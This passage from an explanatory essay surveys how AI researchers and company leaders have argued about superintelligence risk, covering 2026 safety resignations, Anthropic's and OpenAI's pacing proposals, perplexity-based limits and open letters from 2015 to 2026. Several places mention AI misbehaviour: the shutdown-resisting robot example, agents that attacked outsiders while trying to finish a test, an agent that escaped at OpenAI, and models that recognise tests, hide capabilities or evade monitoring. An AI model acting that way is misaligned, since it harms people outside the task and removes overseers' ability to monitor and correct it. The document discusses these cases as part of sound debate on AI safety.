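Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, so his disagreement with them cannot come from knowing the technology less well. He also expects machines to surpass people eventually, but he disagrees about which machines will do so and how hard they will be to control.

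LeCun considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level AI because they understand the physical world poorly and are bad at planning. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a machine that would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions and choose the action that best met its objectives. Its designers would fix some of those objectives permanently, so they could build in limits the machine could not remove.

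This design is close to the kind of agent that worries Russell, since it picks actions by how well they score. Russell and LeCun argued about that worry on Facebook in October 2019. Russell's standard example is a robot that resists being switched off because it could then no longer fetch the coffee. LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee. He added that people would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that competent designers could add new safeguards as problems came up.

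In 2001 Yudkowsky was just as scornful of anyone who might build his Riemann hypothesis machine, but the following year he decided that one of his own designs would have been as deadly. LeCun's argument has the same weakness, because clever people can write a goal badly without noticing. If anyone cites the attacks of July 2026 against him, LeCun can fairly reply that the agents involved were language models, which he never recommended building on. In late 2025 he left Meta, where he had long led AI research, to start a company that develops his alternative to language models.

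Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google and Baidu, thought the danger was too distant to work on. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* found that sceptics at the time repeatedly made two points, that AI was nowhere near human intelligence, with no obvious path to it, and that demands to ban AI research were idiotic. The blog's author, who was worried about AI, agreed with both points and thought the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. They differed from Ng mainly on whether to start preparing early.

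Ng's argument that the danger is distant is weaker now that AI agents do work that would take a skilled person days and help to prove famous conjectures. In 2023 he also said he could not see how AI would cause human extinction, and accused some large companies of spreading the fear because they did not want to compete with open-source models. He tried to get GPT-4 to kill everyone by giving it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, and reported that he had failed. His experiment tested whether the model would obey an order to do harm, but the agents that attacked outsiders in 2026 had received no such order and were trying to finish a test.

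Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, expects people to lose control of AI and does not think they should try to keep it. Slate Star Codex quotes him telling a Future of Life Institute conference that AIs "will not be under our control" and that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". He wanted laws and customs that would help the transition go well, but thought ordinary humans would inevitably become less important. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for machines to succeed them rather than resist.

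Sutton's prediction is therefore closer to Yudkowsky's than to LeCun's, though Sutton draws the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky. The two disagree about what machines would do with their freedom, which new evidence might help resolve, and about whether it matters that humans stay in charge, which no experiment can settle.

### Leaving and staying in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who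 sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his breaking point was that models were becoming harder to monitor while the companies were under pressure to win. Models that know when someone is testing them had once been science fiction, he said, but were now "just a daily fact" of the work. He gave up his equity to leave, so he is unlikely to have left for money.

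Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, also reports Coxon's charge that Anthropic is racing to reach superintelligence first because it believes it is the only responsible AI developer. Yudkowsky had criticised the same reasoning in 2008. He wrote that some AI developers refuse to slow down for fear of being overtaken, and that losing to a rival feels more real to them than making a fatal mistake themselves. He admitted that he used to talk that way too.

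Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His forecast runs to about 2036, while Coxon's runs to about 2030. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Both agreed that the danger was serious and that nobody had solved the problem, but they disagreed about whether someone who believes this should work at Anthropic.

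Samuel Marks, another senior researcher at the company, also supported Coxon, though City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* notes that he spoke in a personal capacity. The computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from current employees more shocking than the resignation, since former employees had made such claims before. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety since 2023. A commentator in Fortune (2026) suggested that Coxon's post spread further than earlier warnings partly because the attack on Hugging Face had just given the public a concrete example.

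Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered a request for comment from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports reported that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Outsiders cannot check Robinson's charge or OpenAI's reply without access to the company.

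On 8 October Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people followed this advice, the companies would find it harder to recruit and might have to slow down. They would also lose the employees most likely to object to a dangerous decision, and the public would hear from fewer insiders like Hubinger.

### The reasons side by side

| Person | Reason given | Date | What the person did |
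|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | An optimiser can steer the world towards any outcome, including a pointless one | 2002 | Stopped trying to build superintelligence |
| Russell | A route to general AI could emerge | 2012–2014 | Began research on control |
| Krueger | Deep learning worked | 2012 | Entered AI because of the risk |
| Hinton | Digital networks can share what they learn | 2023 | Left Google to speak freely |
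| Bengio | ChatGPT made human-level AI seem near | 2023 | Turned to safety research |
| LeCun | Designers can build in limits | View unchanged | Works on another kind of AI |
| Ng | The danger is too distant, and companies exaggerate it | View unchanged | Argues against the alarm |
| Sutton | Machines will succeed people, who should accept it | View unchanged | Advocates preparing for succession |
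| Coxon | Models are harder to monitor and companies are racing | 2026 | Resigned from Anthropic |
| Robinson | OpenAI's culture is broken | 2026 | Resigned from OpenAI |
| Hubinger | Anthropic is trying its best, though it has no plan yet | 2026 | Stayed at Anthropic |

Russell, Krueger, Hinton and Bengio all became more worried when advanced AI began to look closer or more achievable. That supports the view that rising capability drove the shift, at least among people who built AI systems. Yudkowsky, who was not an academic AI researcher, reached his conclusion ten years before deep learning took off.

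### Memory, hindsight and fame

People who change their minds tend to tell the story as a lesson. Yudkowsky wrote his posts to teach readers how to reason, and he treats his younger selves almost as characters, with names like "Eliezer2001", who miss what he can now see. A writer who does this will naturally select the doubts that led to his present view and forget the ones that led nowhere. Hinton's 2015 remarks are valuable because hindsight could not have shaped them. He made them to a reporter eight years before he left Google over the subject.

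Relying on famous researchers also distorts the picture. In 2015 reporters covering AI researchers' views kept quoting Ng and LeCun. Slate Star Codex responded with a list of eminent researchers who took the risk seriously, limited to people who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a singularity in the near future. The list includes Sutton and Hans Moravec, who both welcomed machine successors. Neither the quotes nor the list can show what most researchers believed, because people who read the arguments and are not convinced usually write nothing, and people who become less worried have no reason to resign over it.

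Private worry may be more common than the public accounts suggest. Russell reported in the mid-2010s that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously", and in 2026 Coxon said much the same about executives. Both wanted the public to take the danger seriously, and nobody else can check the conversations they described.

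Slate Star Codex's list includes one less famous case, Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London. He wrote on his website that he had begun to take the singularity very seriously in 2006. He credited Ray Kurzweil's book, which he found sensational but compelling, and the progress he saw in his own field. He wrote that he was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp", and he introduced the subject with a half-joking worry about how respectable scientists would take it.

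## What AI companies say about building superintelligence

Andrew Davison risked only his reputation by taking the singularity seriously, but founders of AI companies have to tell investors and recruits why they mean to build superintelligence. Several have put their reasons in writing, and building superintelligence remains a goal throughout these writings. From about 2015, some founders gave its danger as a reason to build it.

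### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Shane Legg finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. In it he developed a measure of intelligence that he had worked out with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the machine and μ is one of the environments it might face. V is the reward the machine can expect to earn there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. A machine scores well if it earns reward in almost any environment, whatever the reward is for. The formula is therefore consistent with Bostrom's later point that great intelligence can serve almost any goal. Legg ended the thesis by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, but he added that careful preparation might avert disaster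 and bring great prosperity.

Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. That year Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, which Peter Thiel had helped start, and Thiel's venture fund became one of the company's first investors. DeepMind's motto was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". When asked how likely AI was to wipe people out soon after reaching human level, he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale.

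Legg held these views before neural networks took off in 2012 and before Bostrom's book. He was already both pursuing superintelligence and fearing it when the company began.

### Altman's posts and the founding of OpenAI

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In a second post he asked governments to regulate its development. He suggested, among other things, that beyond a certain point developers should use only computers cut off from any network, and that a human should have to approve each round of self-improvement.

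Three months later, Altman wrote to Elon Musk about starting an AI project of his own. The email became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman wasn't writing for the public, but he wanted help from Musk, who was very rich and had already called AI humanity's biggest threat.

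OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion. Its announcement described the possible benefit and damage of human-level AI as equally hard to imagine. John McCarthy had worried about "the bad guys" getting AI, but another exhibit shows that OpenAI's founders soon distrusted one another as well as Google. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was meant to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to set up the company in a way that let him become the dictator.

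In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI responded to the worry about racing by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough. These two commitments are in tension. OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was careful enough, and it has never announced that it was invoking the clause.

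### Anthropic's reasons

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. He recalls his reasons in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He had entered AI in 2014 to speed up medical research, but by 2016 he was working on its risks and questioning whether to be in the field at all. He decided that the risk depends on how developers build AI, so people were wrong to treat it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought a company that built carefully could publish its safety methods and attract the best recruits, and its rivals would have to match it, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

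For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

The essay was written more than five years after the founding, and its author has good reason to remember the founding favorably. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, is closer to the events. In it, the company said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It released Claude only after the gap between the model and publicly available ones had narrowed. Anthropic thus let OpenAI release a chatbot first, though an earlier release of Claude might have made Anthropic well known. The company also said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.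 By 2026 it was often in the lead, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Superintelligence as a public aim

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever used "superintelligence" to mean AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They suggested an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. They also mentioned that developers could agree to limit how fast capability grew each year.

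The post also says OpenAI was building the technology because it expected a far better world to result and thought stopping development would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". It reasoned that the benefits were too tempting, costs were falling every year and more groups were joining in. Because even a global surveillance regime might fail to stop them, the post concludes that "we have to get it right".

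Two months later OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control a superintelligence. OpenAI admitted it had no solution yet. It planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, run many copies, and have them do most of the research. It gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

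The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People who knew the team told Fortune that it never received the promised computing power. OpenAI continued to employ safety researchers, but it dropped its specific plan for the problem it had called most important more than three years before the plan was due to end.

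Sutskever then co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, with a safe superintelligence as its only planned product. The company said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but did not explain how it would know whether it was succeeding. It argued that having no other products would protect it from commercial pressure.

Larger companies adopted the word "superintelligence" in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs, and in an open letter that July he promised everyone a "personal superintelligence". He wrote mostly about what people would do with it, but briefly acknowledged new safety concerns and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download.

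Suleyman formed his own superintelligence team at Microsoft. *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defines superintelligence as the point at which AI beats human-level performance at all tasks. But the "humanist" kind he wants to build, as he describes it on interest.co.nz, is specialised for particular fields, never fully autonomous and "unequivocally subordinate to humanity" forever. Because it is specialised, it is not superintelligence by his own definition. The choice may be wise, since a machine brilliant only at medicine is less likely to outwit its owners than one brilliant at everything. If Microsoft did build the general kind, it would face Norbert Wiener's objection that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

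### "It will be built anyway"

OpenAI and Anthropic justify building superintelligence with much the same argument. They say it could do enormous good or enormous harm, and that the harm depends on how people build it. They expect others to keep building it whatever one company does, so they conclude that a careful company should stay at the front of the field, where it can learn more and set better standards than it could from outside.

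The claim that others would build superintelligence anyway is convincing when it concerns one company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its competitors would carry on. But governments and companies acting together might still be able to stop or delay the work, and OpenAI's 2023 post is inconsistent on this point. It suggested that tracking computing power and energy use might make an international inspectorate workable, yet inspectors who can find every project large enough to need an audit can also find those large enough to break a ban. As costs fall, dangerous projects will eventually become too small to detect, so a ban would not work forever, but even a temporary one might allow years of research.

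Amodei considers a pause both "infeasible and undesirable" because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he values its benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe people could not build AI safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to it.

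Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. Amodei says the risks can become very small "with the right choices", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland cannot prove his estimate either. But a company that misjudges the difficulty has less chance to correct its mistake if it is building at full speed than if it is waiting.

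Every company has to believe that it is more careful than its rivals, and most must be wrong. What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests that sincere intentions are not enough to keep a company careful once it has products to sell.

Some critics think that even the most careful company would not benefit from building superintelligence first. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power* argues that as systems become more intelligent and autonomous, they take power from the people who run them instead of granting it. It accepts that someone might in theory build a controlled superintelligence very slowly from formally verified parts, but that would require companies to reverse nearly all their present priorities.

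### Whether careful builders make the race worse

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives numbers that illustrate the companies' argument. He supposes that superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does, which he says makes stopping alone a bad bet. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 60%, or about 67%, if it competes and 60% if it withdraws.

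The calculation assumes that the other companies behave the same way whether or not Anthropic competes. If Anthropic's presence makes them hurry, and their chance of a good outcome falls from 60% to 50%, the overall chance is 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 50% = 60%, no better than if Anthropic withdrew. If the effect were slightly larger, or Anthropic itself became any less careful, withdrawing would be the better choice. Nobody knows the real figures, but whether Anthropic should compete depends as much on how rivals react as on how careful it is.

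The companies' history gives some reason to think rivals do react to one another. Altman wanted a laboratory because Google had one. Amodei's group and Sutskever both left OpenAI and started competitors. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI out of fear of DeepMind, started xAI in 2023. The founders all said they worried about safety, but each new company added to the competition that worried them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's management declared a "code red" and released its own chatbot within months. Google had the money and researchers to build such systems anyway, so these events do not show how much later the systems would have arrived without OpenAI.

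Amodei says the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he also says it works best for the company in the lead. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing towards superintelligence so that it can pursue the Race to the Top, and that it draws competitors into both races. He thinks the safety gains do not justify the race to superintelligence, because he considers even Anthropic's standards inadequate. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still raise others' standards without leading, which weakens his case for staying ahead.

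There is also evidence that competing companies copy one another's safety measures, as Amodei hoped. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI released a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. These frameworks are voluntary, however, and companies can weaken them.

### The plan for pacing

By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought a race to the top was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly, partly because progress had sped up drastically since about that summer. He proposed letting outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access, having democratic governments and industry set the pace together, and seeking an agreement with China while keeping chip export controls.

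The November essay turns this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model and submit it to outside testing, and the government could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. The newest idea is to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next. Altman's 2015 post had proposed slowing the same process by requiring human approval at each iteration.

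Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model for this purpose. It also said it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

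Lifland's group used a model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. For this longer wait, the group generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All the figures are very uncertain.

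Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a company that makes no progress for six weeks may lose customers and its lead while the world reaches dangerous AI almost as soon as it would have anyway.

### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with measuring them

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and that the same concern for human control is a reason to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than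 people AI can get*, they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This is notable because they argued in 2023 that superintelligence could hardly be stopped, although they add that every frontier lab should make the same commitment.

Constantin notes that the post doesn't specify a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary, Downes (2026) calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) wishes someone could do something about it.

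OpenAI had been more specific about how to measure a limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, and the test text has *N* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln *p*

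and lower is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would score about 0.69. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but cannot say which. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they have reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

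With this measure, nobody needs to guess in advance which dangerous skill to test for. Comparing companies is harder, because Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim notes. If two models predict a passage equally well, the sum in the formula has the same size for both, say 14. A model that splits the passage into 20 tokens then scores 0.70, and one that splits it into 25 scores 0.56. The lower score makes the second model look far more advanced, even though it predicts the passage no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, but the companies would also have to test on the same text.

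Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more basic objections on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures in return. But he pointed out that perplexity covers only pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises solving problems and earns rewards for success. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, yet they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

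Kaplan added that a company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents.

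OpenAI's data support his main point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the published scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, over almost three years. A limit on perplexity would have missed most of the progress in that period, though pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Each measure has its own weakness. For example, a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Using them together with perplexity would at least make cheating harder, because it would require cheating on every measure at once.

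### Advertising, regulatory capture and cost

Marc Andreessen and Andrew Ng accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, saying they spread fear to win rules that work against smaller rivals. Others think the warnings are advertising, since saying a product might end the world makes it sound worth buying. Amodei writes that Anthropic's advocacy has drawn accusations of both hype and regulatory capture.

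The dates weaken the charge that company leaders talk about superintelligence as advertising. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that many of them wrote about it long before they were billionaires running some of the world's most powerful firms. Legg had no company when he wrote his thesis, and Altman published his first blog post on superintelligence ten months before OpenAI existed. But a belief that began sincerely can still become useful, and Altman used his to recruit Musk.

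The details of the proposed rules matter more than the warnings in judging whether AI companies are seeking regulatory capture. In a 2023 post, OpenAI asked governments to exempt companies and open-source projects below a high threshold from licences and audits. A firm trying to crush small competitors would want the opposite. But the threshold also protected OpenAI, because it judged the risks of the systems it was then selling to be comparable to those of other internet technologies. Amodei's outline would be harder on Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with AI rules to protect a company from lawsuits. A waiting period would also restrict the leading companies most, since it applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

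The companies' agreement with the government is milder. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Such an agreement does not shut anyone out. It suits companies that want to avoid binding rules, which is a different self-interest from the one Andreessen suspects.

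The companies have also accepted some competitive disadvantages. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", although it had little choice after an agent escaped. Pachocki admitted that publishing the perplexity figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but then used its right to redact the results. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, a concern it would have whether it wanted to protect its lead or slow the race.

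These sacrifices make it hard to believe that the talk of danger is only advertising, but they are small enough that a company fully intent on winning could make them. No frontier company has yet given up its leading position for the sake of safety, and the argument that careful builders should lead gives it a reason never to do so.

Outsiders cannot always tell whether a company has really given something up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend the time and computing power on their later training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power between different kinds of work. Independent evaluators could answer Archimedes's question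 by checking those figures for November and December.

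## Open letters and joint statements, 2015 to 2026

Unlike an AI company writing about superintelligence, people who sign a joint statement accept words that somebody else chose. Joint statements therefore show what large groups were willing to say together at a given date. The table compares six of them.

| Text | Danger | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on robust and beneficial AI, January 2015 | "Potential pitfalls" | Research | AI researchers, DeepMind's founders, Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
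| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Many, including existential risks | 23 voluntary principles | AI researchers, including leaders at DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Loss of control of civilisation, among others | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Bengio, Russell and Musk, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
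| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Extinction | Making the risk a global priority | Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Many, from economic obsolescence to extinction | A conditional ban on developing superintelligence | Hinton, Bengio and a wide range of public figures |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Progress too fast to understand or control | Tools for slowing AI development | AI company employees, including Amodei and Pachocki |

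### How the danger changed

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter released around the time of the Puerto Rico conference, called for research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". A longer accompanying list of research topics included both the loss of control over superintelligence and legal liability for self-driving cars. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge centre that Martin Rees co-founded, lists Stuart Russell, Eric Horvitz, all three founders of DeepMind, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the first 70 or so signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun also signed. The signatories could all agree to the letter because it did not require them to take a position on superintelligence.

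The conference that drafted the Asilomar principles kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported. One principle says that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and another calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems that improve themselves. Both allow developers to build these systems if they meet those conditions.

The March 2023 letter asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also mentioned propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs. The May statement mentioned no AI risk except extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reprints its single sentence, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

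Among these texts, only the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on superintelligence itself, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers would build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The public could therefore refuse a system even if every scientist considered it safe.

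*Pacing the Frontier* warns that once AI systems do AI research, capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, and the danger is now the speed of development more than a particular kind of machine. The language is milder than in 2023, although the people using it are much closer to the work, so the strength of the wording is a poor measure of how worried the signatories are.

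### Which texts company leaders sign

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May 2023 statement, which did not ask them to stop their work, but not the pause letter, which called for a six-month halt to their largest training runs. The leaders of the main AI companies also did not sign the 2025 letter proposing a ban on superintelligence development, according to a newsletter quoted in Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, did sign it.

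The call for a ban drew signatures from a much wider public. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among the signatories, as well as religious leaders and major political figures from the left and the right. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) mentions the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon. More than 71,000 people have since signed. The signatures are good evidence that the worry had spread beyond AI research, but they provide little evidence of what AI researchers themselves thought.

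In July 2026 company leaders went further than before. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It left open whether anyone should use them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text, and Dario Amodei signed it. Anthropic's employees were to some extent following their employer, which on 4 June had become the first leading company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

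A copy of the list from the day of publication, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 1,134 signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz found the absence of xAI conspicuous. He also quotes Andrew Trask's estimate, based on early signatures and employee counts from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Employees who hadn't signed did not necessarily disagree, since Trask counted on the evening of the first day and many of the employees in his totals presumably do no AI research.

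### The intelligence explosion paper

On 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues published a paper making the full argument that the July letter was too short to include. Three of its 22 authors have won the Turing Award: Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote other work with Barto, by contrast thinks people should accept machine successors. Stan reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic took part in a personal capacity.

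Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, is perhaps the most significant name, because he co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. But many of his co-authors had been worried for years. Seven of the 22 also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The list also includes a philosopher, an economist and several policy specialists, so it is not a sample of AI researchers.

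The paper reports that AI had written over 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026. This is an imperfect measure of AI's share of research, because a person may still decide what the code should do. Anthropic also estimated that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, and that success on a benchmark does not always make real work faster.

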